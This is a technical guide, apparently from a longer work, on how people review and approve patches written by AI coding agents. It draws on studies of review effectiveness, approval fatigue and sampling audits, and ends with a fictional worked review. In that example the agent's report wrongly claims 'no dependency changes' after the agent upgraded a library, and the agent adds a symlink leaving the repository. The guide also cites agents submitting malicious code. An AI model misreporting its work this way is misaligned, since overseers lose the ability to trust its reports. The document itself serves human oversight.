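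The reviewer must be able to tell the agent's text from the gate's. If the host formats the agent's report as a web page, the reviewer may mistake a heading such as "All checks passed" for a test result. It is safer to display everything the agent wrote as plain text in a labelled box, without working links or images from other servers.

### The page from top to bottom

1. The task in the user's exact words, with the names of the person who requested it and the person who has agreed to maintain the result. Without the task, a reviewer can judge whether the code works but not whether anyone wanted it.
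2. The base commit, the patch hash, the repository and the target branch. An approval covers only this combination. SLSA also ties approvals to one context, so moving an approved patch to another repository normally requires a new review.
3. Every file in the patch, with its resolved path, its type and the number of lines added and removed. For a link, the page gives the target, which some coding assistants' approval prompts left out.
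4. Exceptions from the machine checks, such as a new dependency or executable bit. Each needs its own answer, so that one click can't approve them all. The checks that passed need only one line.
5. Changes outside the requested scope. The reviewer should see these before reading the code, because a well-written edit can seem reasonable even if nobody asked for it.
6. Results from the host's own test run, including missing tests, skipped tests and changed lines that no test ran. These show the reviewer where to read most closely.
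7. The patch itself.
8. The agent's report, with each claim marked as supported, contradicted or unsupported.

Reviewers care more about ownership when AI has written the code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) asked 239 practitioners matching questions about changes written by people and by AI. Unclear ownership was a main reason to stop reviewing for 29.3% of them when AI had written the change, compared with 14.6% when a person had. When asked to choose the two most useful things to receive with an AI-written change, about a third picked a statement that someone could explain and maintain it, while only 12.6% picked the name of a maintainer. The page should therefore record that the named maintainer has accepted responsibility for explaining and maintaining the change, as well as giving their name.

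The host can copy most of the eight items from earlier steps, but scope takes more work. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, a 2026 paper, describes how a change can match its request exactly, include unrelated edits, leave something out, or both include unrelated edits and leave something out. Unrelated edits make defects harder to find. The host can list files outside the area the task names, and a model can point out edits that seem unrelated, but the reviewer has to decide whether they belong. The page also needs a line for parts of the request that no edit seems to address, such as the invoice rounding in the shop program.

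Open questions belong directly under the task. In *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description*, Pirouzkhah, Gonçalves and Bacchelli (2026) studied 80,000 pull requests and found that, of the elements of a description, stating the kind of feedback wanted best predicted acceptance and reviewer engagement. This doesn't show that reviewers made better decisions, but a question such as "Should refunds round like sales?" at least presents the choice to someone who can make it.

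### Which file comes first

Most review tools list files alphabetically, and the order can affect which defects reviewers find. In *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022), 106 participants reviewed a change to five short Java files, two of which contained a planted defect. One defect was a condition that left out a customer level. Of the participants who saw that file first, 61% found the defect, compared with 36% of those who saw it last. For the other defect, a missing `break` statement, the difference was not statistically significant. The first file was on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. More than 70% of participants thought position had made no difference.

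That experiment predates today's agents, and one of its two defects showed no clear effect. Newer evidence from real projects also suggests a small effect. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) examined 330,343 pull requests and found that the share of files later needing bug fixes rose from 56.7% in first position to 61.5% in thirtieth. A later bug fix is a rough measure, since it doesn't prove the reviewer could have seen the fault.

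Reordering files takes little effort, so even a small benefit justifies it. The host can put files with exceptions first, then the main logic, then the code that calls it, and mechanical edits last. Tests should appear beside the code they test, because reviewers tend to neglect them. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), projects that merge some changes without review skipped review for 69% of agents' test changes but only 25% of their bug fixes.

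The agent shouldn't set the order in which the changes appear, because it could put its weakest work at the end. But reviewers should be free to move around. In *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) showed developers a design that led from an overview to files and then to small groups of edits. Several developers objected to the fixed sequence. A page can let reviewers move freely and still mark the files they haven't opened.

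### Why the agent's report comes last

There is a reasonable case for showing the report first, because a reader who knows what a patch is meant to do can follow it more easily. *Human in the Agentic Loop* (Ou, 2026) describes a tool that shows a summary of intent, then records of the run, then the diff. Developers may prefer this order too. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) reports that developers at the company WirelessCar mostly preferred an AI-written review at the start to one they had to request, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

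However, what people see first can narrow what they look for. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professional developers reviewed programs with or without an automated review as a starting point. Those given an automated review concentrated on the places it mentioned. They found more minor problems but did not find more of the serious ones, and they saved no time. An agent's report might likewise direct reviewers towards the parts of the work that the agent chose to describe.

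Research on anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first judgment one sees, gives weaker support. *The Mind Is a Powerful Place* (2020) found that a displayed score for how easy code was to understand strongly shifted developers' own ratings. The score didn't seem to affect how quickly or correctly they answered questions about the code. A confident report might therefore make a reviewer more willing to approve a patch without reducing their understanding of it.

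People can also commit to a judgment before they see a recommendation. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises research in which committing first reduced automatic acceptance more reliably than explanations did. But three measures of this general kind failed in an experiment with 373 participants on psychiatric risk decisions. Jarmak suggests asking reviewers to name the failure they expect before they see the test result, but warns that experienced reviewers may learn to type meaningless text instead.

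None of these experiments compared showing an agent's report before the patch with showing it after, so the case for putting the report last is tentative. The user's request at the top of the page already gives the purpose of the change, which is what a reader mainly needs to get oriented. For a high-risk patch, the page could prompt the reviewer to write one sentence on the most likely fault before it shows the report. Prompting for this on every patch would probably produce the meaningless text that Jarmak describes.

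### Keeping a patch small enough to read

Each patch should carry out one task, so that the reviewer can accept or refuse it as a whole. A good review page can't make up for a patch that combines several tasks. If the agent fixes rounding and also tidies the login code, the gate should require two patches, even if both changes are good.

Mechanical edits should be separate from changes in logic. If an agent renames a function in 60 files and changes one condition in the same patch, the reviewer can easily miss the changed condition. If the rename arrives as its own patch, with the command that produced it, the host can run that command on the base commit in a disposable machine and compare the result with the patch. If they match, the reviewer can read the command and a few examples instead of all 60 files.

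The host should also rebuild generated files from their reviewed source, as it does for minified code, and show only whether the results match the files in the patch. If the patch changes the generator, the host can run the old and new versions on the same input and show the reviewer how the output differs.

Older studies linked larger changes with less effective review, and many guidelines recommend keeping changes small. But Rahman, Codabux and Roy found that pull requests with around ten files had the lowest rate of later bug fixes, while very small and very large ones had higher rates. They suggest that very small changes may lack context. Another possible explanation is that many tiny changes repair files that were already full of bugs.

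Reviewers give each file less attention when a patch is large. In the same study, each additional file reduced the odds that any given file received a comment by about 8.7%, so ten more files would reduce them by about 60%. But comments are a poor measure of defects found, and files with more comments weren't less likely to need later fixes. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites an analysis of agents' changes in which larger ones were less likely to be merged for every agent studied. That may reflect the quality of the work as much as the difficulty of reviewing it.

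A team could start by returning any patch that has more than ten files or 400 changed lines to review, not counting files that the host has reproduced. The file limit roughly matches the range of file counts with the fewest later fixes. The line limit is only a guess, which the team should adjust as it learns which faults its reviewers miss. The gate should return the patch to the agent before a person opens it, with a request for smaller patches that each compile and pass the tests.

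Some changes can't be split this way, for example when a function and all its callers must change together. A person can then grant an exception and allow more time, and the page can still group related edits across files. Heander and colleagues surveyed 43 developers who had watched a video of the design. Grouping was the highest-rated of its three levels, at 3.91 out of 5, and several respondents wrote that it would help them understand a change even if they couldn't apply each group separately.

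### When a diff is not enough

A diff shows how the code changed but may not show what the program now does. Plannotator, which makes a tool for reviewing agents' work, suggests adding other evidence only when the change calls for it:

| Change | Evidence | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| User interface | Screenshots before and after, at desktop and phone sizes, including error messages | Hidden buttons, overlapping text, missing messages |
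| Data migration | Counts from a rehearsal on a copy of the data, the time taken, and samples of rejected rows | Lost or duplicated records, and a longer outage than planned |
| Parser (code that turns text into structured data) | A table of difficult inputs with the old, new and expected outputs | Inputs that the new code accepts but misreads |

In a migration rehearsal, the output and rejection counts have to add up to the input count. If 10,000 orders go in, 9,988 come out and the program reports nine rejections, three orders are missing. The diff might still look fine, and the tests might not catch the loss if they use only five invented orders.

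A parser table can be just as revealing. Suppose an agent changes the shop program to accept prices with a decimal comma, as much of Europe writes them:

| Input | Old output | New output | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| `12.50` | 12.50 | 12.50 | 12.50 |
| `12,50` | Error | 12.50 | 12.50 |
| `1,250` | 1250.00 | 1.25 | 1250.00 |

The last row shows that the patch would price a 1,250-euro item at 1.25 euros. As with tests, the expected values should come from a person or the specification, not from the agent.

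The host should produce this evidence from the stored patch and label it with the patch's hash, because an agent's screenshot may be genuine but show an earlier version. Each item should also include the claim it supports, and the host should remove customer data from screenshots and sample rows. Teams shouldn't add evidence just because they can, since *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) still lists which evidence improves the review of AI-written changes as a question for future research.

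### Four possible decisions

| Decision | When to use it | What the gate records |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | The reviewer accepts this patch on this base | The reviewer, the time, the patch hash, the base commit, the target branch, the answer to each exception and any remaining doubt |
| Return with reasons | The task is wanted but the patch or its evidence falls short | The patch hash, each problem with its file and line, and what would settle it |
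| Reject | Nobody wants the change, or the approach is wrong | The patch hash, the reason, and whether the task is closed or needs a new attempt |
| Escalate | The reviewer lacks the knowledge or authority to decide | The patch hash, the question, the person who must answer it and what the reviewer has already checked |

Only the first lets the applier act. If nobody decides before a deadline, the patch stays blocked.

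A reviewer may be unable to check one part of a change that is probably fine. Rahman, Alam and colleagues asked their respondents what they would usually do in that position:

| Response | Human-written change | AI-written change |
|---|---|---|
| Approve and note the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Ask for specific evidence | 44.7% | 28.7% |
| Block until someone resolves it | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Ask another reviewer | 11.0% | 16.5% |

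These are questionnaire answers, not observed behaviour. Blocking is safe, but the agent can't act on it unless the reviewer says what is missing. "Return with reasons" therefore needs a specific request, such as "run the refund tests with negative totals", rather than "I don't trust this".

The gate should store the decision and the discussion with the patch and prevent later edits. SLSA's fourth source level requires two trusted people to agree to each change to a protected branch. An agent isn't a person, so at that level a patch it submits by itself needs two human reviewers.

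### The second round

When the agent sends a new version, the page should show both the changes since the last review and the whole patch, because either view alone can hide a fault.

Suppose the rounding patch added a function that rejected negative amounts, and a reviewer returned it because `src/invoices.py` still rounded the old way. The agent now makes invoices use the function and removes the check for negative amounts, because invoices can include refunds. The whole patch doesn't show this removal, because it compares the new code with the base commit, which never had the function. The removal appears only in the changes since the last review.

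Those changes don't show the basket code, which the agent didn't change. The basket relied on the function to reject negative totals, so a customer might now be able to place an order with a negative total. To notice this, the reviewer has to see the basket code and the new function together, as they appear in the whole patch.

If the main branch has moved between review rounds, comparing the two finished versions would mix colleagues' changes with the agent's. The host should apply the old and new patches to separate copies of the new base and compare the results. If the old patch no longer applies, the host should report this on the page and request a full review.

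SLSA's *Source* includes an example control that requires reviewers to see the full contents of what changed since the version they last reviewed, not just a list of files. For the most sensitive repositories, it also requires every earlier approval to be cancelled when the proposal changes, though the same person may approve again.

Above the two views, the page should list each reason from the previous round beside the lines meant to address it. The agent can suggest the match, but the reviewer decides whether the problem is solved. The host also has to repeat every machine check and test on the new version, since even a small correction can bring in a new dependency or link.

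## What human inspection catches and where it fails

A person who approves a patch accepts both that the code works and that the project should have it. Programs and models can do much of the checking of the code, but only someone who knows the project can judge whether anyone wants the change, whether it fits the design and whether it is worth maintaining for years. People also miss many faults in code that looks finished, so a gate should save their attention for these questions about the project.

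### What maintainers refuse after the tests pass

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, asked four maintainers of open-source Python projects to review 296 patches written by agents as if they were ordinary pull requests. Most of the patches had already passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real issues. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an agent had written each patch.

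METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the agent patches that pass the tests. To allow for inconsistent judgment, METR also had the maintainers review 47 human-written patches that their projects had already merged. They accepted 68% of these, so METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68, which turns 34% into 50%. After this adjustment, agents scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the tests.

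Reviewers refused some patches over style or the project's standards. They refused others because the patches broke code elsewhere or didn't fix the issue, although the tests had passed. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, and the agents had one attempt with no feedback, so the refusal rate may be lower for current agents that can respond to a review. METR expects better prompting to remove many of the problems.

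The maintainers also rejected about a third of the changes their own projects had accepted, so a single rejection is weak evidence that a patch is bad. They rated around 85% of the human-written patches as at least 80% ready, which suggests they disagreed mostly about finishing touches.

A person may also know rules that appear nowhere in the repository. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested model reviewers on five short functions, each of which broke an industry convention. One function marked an aircraft part as due for maintenance only when it had reached its limits for both flying hours and flight cycles, though reaching either should be enough. Detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and how obscure the convention was. Five functions are too few to establish a general detection rate, but they show why a reviewer needs to know the business as well as the programming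 language.

Programs are better than people at exact and repetitive work, such as comparing hashes, resolving paths and running every test on a clean checkout. Models have also become good at finding ordinary bugs. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces CRBugBench, a benchmark that includes 1,000 open-source changes, each containing a bug that developers later confirmed. The best review agent, which used Claude Opus 5, named the bug among its top five findings in 71.9% of cases, and in 64.2% of cases where developers had discovered the bug only after merging.

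The agents did worse on large, mixed changes and on bugs that depended on distant code. Their performance also dropped by up to 25.5% on private company code, and the headline figures leave out false alarms. Even so, a model that finds many of the bugs that a project's original review missed is worth running before human review.

### Faults that reviewers miss

Reviewers find faults much more easily when something visibly fails. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes contained a defect that passed the available checks. Participants readily found the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while remaining highly confident. Some ran general checks that couldn't reveal the defect, and others saw evidence of the defect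 but misread that evidence.

An output gate's automatic checks remove most visible failures before a person opens the patch. The faults that remain are the kind people are worst at finding, and the reviewer sees the patch alongside a list of passed tests. A reviewer can look for these faults by running a case the tests don't cover on a disposable machine. In the shop program, that might be a refund or a discounted order.

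Security problems are also easy to miss when the task doesn't mention them. In 14 coding sessions described in *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), only two participants caught such problems in AI-written code. One noticed that a page for editing profiles used the user identity in the submitted request without verifying it, so any user could change another's profile. The second asked the AI whether any security concerns remained. The other 12 either didn't review for security or were satisfied with code that still had vulnerabilities.

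Fourteen sessions are too few to give a reliable rate. But CodeQL's standard queries also missed flaws of this kind in Chen and colleagues' tests, so a team can't rely on either a scanner or a reader to notice a missing permission check. For any patch that adds a way to read or change data, the review page could include questions about who may use it and which line enforces that.

Spending longer on code doesn't necessarily make a review more thorough. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners as they reviewed short files. People had written all the code, but labels attributed parts of it to a language model. Practitioners looked at the labelled parts for up to 60% longer, but their eyes moved in jumps as large as those on the unlabelled parts, which the researchers took to mean that the practitioners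 were no more thorough. The experiment didn't measure how many faults they found.

A randomised trial in late 2024 found a smaller increase. Reviewers who saw AI-written fixes beside a change spent 5.5% longer looking at it, according to *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025). Engineers said they felt responsible for checking the fixes too. Collapsing the fixes for reviewers removed the delay.

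Labels can also affect how reviewers judge code. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, had 447 Microsoft engineers review the same four pieces of code under different labels. A note that the author had used AI made no detectable difference, but the engineers rated the same code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when the label gave the author a junior title. A review page should therefore leave out authors' job titles.

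Nearly all of these engineers used AI to write code themselves, and the label named a human author, so the result may not hold for patches that an agent submits alone. The study also didn't report how many planted bugs the engineers found. Some engineers left no comments even on code with planted bugs, so the researchers began requiring at least one comment partway through. A gate could also require a comment, but that wouldn't prove that anyone read the code.

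### Approval fatigue

Anthropic uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people see so many prompts that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic reports that in its experiment with 1,053 paid testers, people blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The company's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate did not change with session length.

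Each tester saw one dangerous command, in a project that wasn't their own, and Anthropic sells the classifier. Still, testers approved five out of six dangerous commands early on, before they had much time to tire, so fewer prompts would solve only part of the problem. People also need enough context to understand what they are approving.

Many users respond to frequent approval prompts by turning them off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Sixty-two percent of users had either used the mode that skips prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off.

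OpenAI saw similar behaviour among Codex users. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that some users switch to an unrestricted mode, while others approve commands they don't fully understand. A sizeable minority of OpenAI's own users had allowed every command beginning with `python`, which lets an agent run almost anything.

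They argue for giving these approvals to a separate agent, partly so that long runs don't have to wait for a person. The agent doing the task is also under pressure to treat an approval as an obstacle. An agent that only judges requests doesn't have that conflict, and developers can test it separately. Delegating approvals during the run also leaves people with more attention for the finished patch at the export gate.

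Frequent exported patches can cause the same fatigue as frequent requests to approve commands. A reviewer who has approved 30 good patches in a row may start approving them out of habit, like someone who has clicked through 30 harmless commands.

### What happened when a company doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed field evidence, from a study of 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company reached it in the tenth month.

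Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but roughly doubled the number they approved without comment. Reviewers probably gave the extra changes less attention, although an approval without comment can follow careful reading.

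Merge and revert rates changed little during this time. The steady merge rate shows that the extra changes reached the product instead of piling up in a queue, but it is weak evidence of their quality because the review that decides what merges had become more automatic.

Reverts, which undo merged changes, are more informative, and their share fell slightly. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But they also estimate that reverts per developer rose by a factor of 1.4 while pull requests per developer rose by a factor of 1.8. The share of reverts can therefore fall by about a fifth while the team handles 40% more of them.

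A revert happens only after someone notices a fault and decides to undo the change rather than repair it. The revert rate therefore misses undiscovered vulnerabilities, outages fixed in other ways and code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. The researchers found no unusual rise in bug fixes in the two weeks after AI-written changes, but they couldn't link those fixes to particular files. The study covered one company with generous AI budgets, so others may see different results.

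Many changes in public projects also get little visible review. Of 33,596 pull requests by agents in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 61.4% had no recorded review, agents alone reviewed 22.6%, and people visibly took part in reviewing only 15.9%. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79.0% of merged pull requests that people had made with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. These records can't show whether someone read the code before opening the pull request.

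Other studies seem to show reviewers paying more attention to agents' work. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), pull requests from four of the five agents studied drew more comments on average than those by people. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds than human-written code. Agents' work could get more discussion overall even if many changes receive none, because a few receive long discussions. A team should therefore track how many patches merge without a substantive human review, since the average number of comments may not reveal them.

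*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human comments per thousand lines fell across 224 organisations for all types of pull request, not just AI-written ones. Once agents fill the review queue, code written by people may get less attention too.

### Reading every line

Reviewers have reason to read every line because any line can contain the fault, and they can't know in advance which one does. METR's maintainers rejected patches that had passed every test, often for reasons no test could check. Someone who has read the whole change is also better prepared to repair it later.

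Human review can also stop deliberate attacks. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes an open-source maintainer who recognised malicious code from an agent and rejected it. The institute warns that in several such cases the attack was only narrowly stopped, by human vigilance rather than by a technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

That warning also applies to all reading, because a person can read every line and still miss a silent defect. Full reading is safe only if the team limits how many patches agents may submit, sets aside time for review and lets unread patches wait. Without these conditions, reviewers will start to skim, but the record will still show a full human review.

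### Reading in proportion to risk

A mistake in a payment calculation can do more harm than one in an internal help page, so reviewers should spend more time on the payment code. Yang et al. recommend matching both human and automated review to the complexity of a change, because their review agents were weakest on large and mixed changes. He et al. advise companies to decide in advance which changes may merge without human review and to monitor the code that people no longer read.

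People already adjust their effort in this way, but not always well. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users, who described checking less when stakes seemed low, but also when they were in a hurry or the system had done well before, neither of which makes the next patch less risky.

This approach is safe only if fixed rules set the risk level before anyone reads the agent's report. The rules can be based on which files changed, what data those files handle and how easily the team could undo any harm. A login change should stay high-risk even if it is one line long. If the rules can't classify a patch, the gate should treat it as high-risk.

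Careless mistakes and deliberate attacks are more likely to get through in the low-risk group. The team should read a random sample of those patches in full and move a whole category to a higher level if it finds serious faults.

### Letting a model review and auditing samples

The strongest argument for automated review is that models work at the same pace however many patches arrive and are improving quickly. The best score on CRBugBench rose from 47.7% to 71.9% in five months. *The End of Code Review* (2026) goes further, claiming in its subtitle that "Coding Agents Supersede Human Inspection".

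However, a model's verdict can be worse than its analysis. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Claude models on plausible but incorrect patches. In one setting, the Haiku model accepted 28 incorrect patches, including 16 whose defects it had named in its reviews. A gate that checks only the verdict would have merged them. The gate should hold any patch for which the model reports a specific functional concern, even if the model approves it.

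Auditing a sample of patches shows how well the model is doing but misses most individual bad patches. Suppose a model approves 400 patches a week, four of them are bad, and a person audits 20 chosen at random. The audit has about a 19% chance of including at least one bad patch. Over ten such weeks, the chance rises to about 87%, but by then the model has approved around 40 bad patches. Even if a person finds nothing wrong in 200 randomly chosen patches, up to about 1.5% of all patches could still be bad.

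This approach therefore suits only changes that the team can undo completely, in code where the model has a measured record. A person must choose the sample at random, audit it without seeing the model's verdict and have the power to stop automatic merging. The team should also repeat its measurements whenever the model or its instructions change.

For most repositories, the best default is to have a model review every patch first, then have people read the riskier ones more closely. Reading every line still makes sense for code that controls money, access or safety. Sampling alone suits generated documentation and similar changes that are easy to reverse.

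### How many reviewer hours this takes

A team can estimate its review load with a short formula:

```
hours = rounds × (patches × lines ÷ reading rate
                  + patches × fixed time)
```

Suppose a team receives 20 patches a day, averaging 150 changed lines each, and a reviewer reads 300 lines an hour. The reviewer also spends six minutes per patch reading the task, checking the exceptions and writing the decision. If 30% of patches come back once for another full review, patches average 1.3 rounds of review.

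Reading all 3,000 lines takes ten hours a day, and fixed time adds two more. Multiplying those 12 hours by 1.3 gives 15.6 hours. If each reviewer can read carefully for two hours a day, the team needs eight reviewers.

| Approach | What people read each day | Reviewer hours | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every line | All 20 patches in full | 15.6 | 8 |
| By risk | Four patches in full, a third of the lines in ten, and only a two-minute summary of six | 6.8 | 4 |
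| Model first | Two patches that the model flags and two random samples, in full | 3.1 | 2 |

Twenty patches a day is realistic for a small team. At the company He and colleagues studied, active developers averaged 44 pull requests each in April 2026, so ten of them would produce about 20 per working day. To read every line, eight of those ten developers would have to spend two hours a day reviewing.

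The reading rate is an assumption that each team should replace with its own measurements. The practitioners in Khojah and colleagues' experiment had up to ten minutes per file of about 77 lines, or roughly 460 lines an hour if they used all ten minutes. But the files were simple and self-contained, and nobody checked whether the readers found the faults. Almost any reviewer can read faster by noticing less, so a team should measure its rate on patches where reviewers did find known faults.

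The formula also needs the mean patch size, since a few very large patches can take up most of the reading time without affecting the median. Counting only patches can also hide growth in the amount of code each reviewer has to read. At He and colleagues' company, each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests as before, while the median size rose from 35 lines to 61. If the mean grew by the same proportion as the median, the number of lines per reviewer rose by a factor of about 3.5.

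When the estimate exceeds the available hours, the team can submit fewer patches, add reviewers or deliberately accept less reading for some types of change. If it does none of these, reviewers will decide for themselves what to skip, without anyone else knowing what they skipped.

### Testing the gate with known-bad patches

A team can measure how well its review gate works by submitting patches it knows are bad. Good test cases include reintroduced bugs, missing permission checks and working changes that nobody requested. Reviewers should know that these tests happen, but not which patches are tests.

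1. Someone outside the review rota prepares each bad patch and records its fault in advance. A colleague confirms that the fault is real.
2. The host adds the patch's hash to a list that the applier must always refuse, so that a mistaken approval can't merge it.
3. The patch goes through the normal gate with a realistic task and report, mixed with ordinary work.
4. The team counts it as caught only if a check or reviewer identifies the recorded fault. A refusal over an unrelated matter doesn't count.
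5. The team reveals the test soon afterwards and discusses any miss without blaming the reviewer.

The team should also include patches that it knows are good. Otherwise, a gate that refused everything would get a perfect score.

Suppose the gate catches 18 of 20 bad patches. The observed rate is 90%, but 20 patches leave considerable uncertainty. A Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the true rate:

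```
centre     = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)
half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)
```

Here `p` is 0.9, `n` is 20, and `z` is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The centre is 0.836 and the half-width is 0.137, so the interval runs from about 70% to 97%. The gate may miss anywhere from one bad patch in 33 to almost one in three. Catching 180 of 200 would narrow the interval to between 85% and 93%. If the gate caught only 15 of 20 in the next round, its interval would be 53% to 89%. That overlaps the earlier interval so much that the drop could easily be chance.

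The total can also hide how well reviewers are doing. Suppose automatic checks caught 12 of the 20 bad patches and reviewers caught six of the remaining eight. The reviewers' rate is 75%, but with only eight patches the interval runs from 41% to 93%. A team that wants to know whether human review works should therefore plant mostly faults that its automatic checks miss.

These intervals apply only to the kinds of fault the team thought to plant. Reviewers may also be more alert during a month of tests. Running a few tests every month and combining the results gives a better estimate than one large exercise a year.

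### Who may approve

The person who approves a patch should not be the one who requested it. The requester may have described the task wrongly, and if the agent followed that description, both would consider the result correct. The requester may also be in a hurry to use the patch.

Code hosts often stop authors from approving their own pull requests, but that rule may not help when the listed author is an agent's account. The gate should record who gave the agent its task, and the applier should reject that person's approval. Another agent's approval shouldn't count as the human approval.

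A reviewer can also gradually become an author of the code. More than a quarter of the human comments in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* steered the agent rather than assessing its code. Asking for a missing test is ordinary review, but someone who has told the agent how to design the solution can no longer review it independently. For high-risk code, a different reviewer should make the final decision.

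The approver also needs to know the code and its purpose. A reasonable minimum is that they have recently worked on the affected part of the program or are responsible for maintaining it. If the patch depends on specialist rules, such as those for tax or aircraft maintenance, it may need approval from both a programmer and someone who knows those rules.

The reviewer must be able to refuse a patch without being punished. This is difficult when the company rewards merged pull requests, because each refusal lowers a colleague's count. It is also difficult when the requester is the reviewer's manager. This may become more common, since managers at He and colleagues' company had the largest proportional rise in output after they started using AI, about 86%. The gate should assign a manager's patches to someone who doesn't report to that manager.

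A developer who works alone can't meet all of these conditions. They can still wait until the next day, reread their original request and run a model reviewer from a different company before deciding. The receipt should record the result as self-approved, so anyone who later relies on the code knows no second person reviewed it.

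## One review from export to merge, worked through

The review below is fictional, including its people, hashes and times. A small Python service stores hotel bookings that suppliers send as text files. A support engineer gives an agent this task: "Suppliers write the day first, but we store 03/04/2026 as 4 March. Fix it, and document the date formats we accept."

Two other people have to approve the result. A developer who maintains the service reviews the code, and the data manager, who deals with the suppliers, confirms the rule about dates.

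### The bundle

The bundle follows the layout of OpenAI's migration example, with a receipt added. It contains `change.patch`, `report.md`, `result.json`, `run.jsonl` (the execution log) and `receipt.json`. The host computed the patch from the stopped sandbox and then listed its contents with `git apply --numstat --summary`:

```
24   0   docs/dates.md
3    0   docs/index.md
1    0   docs/samples
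6    4   src/bookings/dates.py
3    3   src/bookings/importer.py
9    29  tests/test_dates.py
29   29  uv.lock
 create mode 100644 docs/dates.md
 create mode 120000 docs/samples
```

The numbers are lines added and removed. The patch touches seven files and changes 140 lines. Only the last line of the listing shows that `docs/samples` is a symbolic link.

In its report, the agent wrote that it had corrected the date order and documented the formats, and added "all tests pass, no dependency changes". The host's receipt, abridged here, already casts doubt on the second claim:

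```
{
  "base_commit":  "7c20",
  "patch_sha256": "a91e",
  "commands": [
    {"event": 9,  "run": "uv lock --upgrade-package python-dateutil", "exit": 0},
    {"event": 16, "run": "uv run pytest", "exit": 1},
    {"event": 23, "run": "uv run pytest", "exit": 0}
  ],
  "network": ["pypi.org", "files.pythonhosted.org"],
  "signer":  "gate-host-1"
}
```

The machine checks gave these results:

| Check | Result |
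|---|---|
| Paths, links and modes | Refused: `docs/samples` points to `../../feeds/samples` |
| Protected files | Held: `uv.lock` changed, but `pyproject.toml` did not |
| Secrets, hidden text and static analysis | No new findings |
| Original tests on the old code | 212 passed |
| Original tests on the new code | 208 passed, 4 failed |
| Agent's version of the tests on the new code | 209 passed |
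| Agent's new test on the old code | Failed, as it should |

The link alone is enough to block the patch. The gate still ran the other checks so that the agent would get every finding at once. It ran them on a disposable machine where the link pointed to nothing.

### A link out of the repository

The path check flagged the link because its target is outside the repository. The reason recorded in the log is innocent. The agent had found a folder of sample supplier files beside its working copy and linked to it so the new documentation could show an example. The three lines it added to `docs/index.md` direct readers to that folder.

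On the company's build server, however, the same path might lead to real supplier files. A program that follows links while building the documentation could then publish customers' names, so an attacker could obtain those files with this one line alone.

The gate rejects such links whatever their purpose, so the reviewer doesn't have to work out which explanation is true. They ask the agent to remove the link and the lines in `docs/index.md`, and to put a short made-up example in `docs/dates.md`. They also ask the operator why the samples were in the sandbox. OpenAI advises staging only the target checkout, the task instructions and the files the run needs.

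### A lockfile change missing from the report

The protected-file check held the change to `uv.lock`, and the comparison of the report with the patch marked the report's claim of "no dependency changes" as contradicted. The service's package manager, uv, did not flag the change. Its own check, `uv lock --check`, passed because the new lockfile still fits the unchanged manifest.

Lockfiles often change by accident. Astral's *Locking and syncing* explains that `uv run` updates an outdated lockfile before it runs the requested command. Different versions of uv also format the file differently. In *Force newest lock file format (revision = 3, upload-time=...)* (2025), an issue on uv's tracker, a developer complains that older versions remove the upload times, which causes many unrelated changes. The sandbox had an older version of uv than the team used, and 52 of the 58 changed lines differ only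 in format.

The other six lines move python-dateutil, the library that reads the dates, from version 2.8.2 to 2.9.0.post0. Automatic locking can't account for them because, according to Astral, uv keeps the locked version unless the project's constraints exclude it, and the manifest still allowed 2.8.2. The lines changed because the agent asked for the upgrade, which is event 9 in the receipt.

The agent may have tried a newer version to fix the bug and then not undone the upgrade. More seriously, someone may have used 52 lines of noise to hide a package from another server. The host found the expected registry and a matching hash. It also turned on uv's malware check, a preview feature that compares the lockfile with a public database of malicious packages, and got no match.

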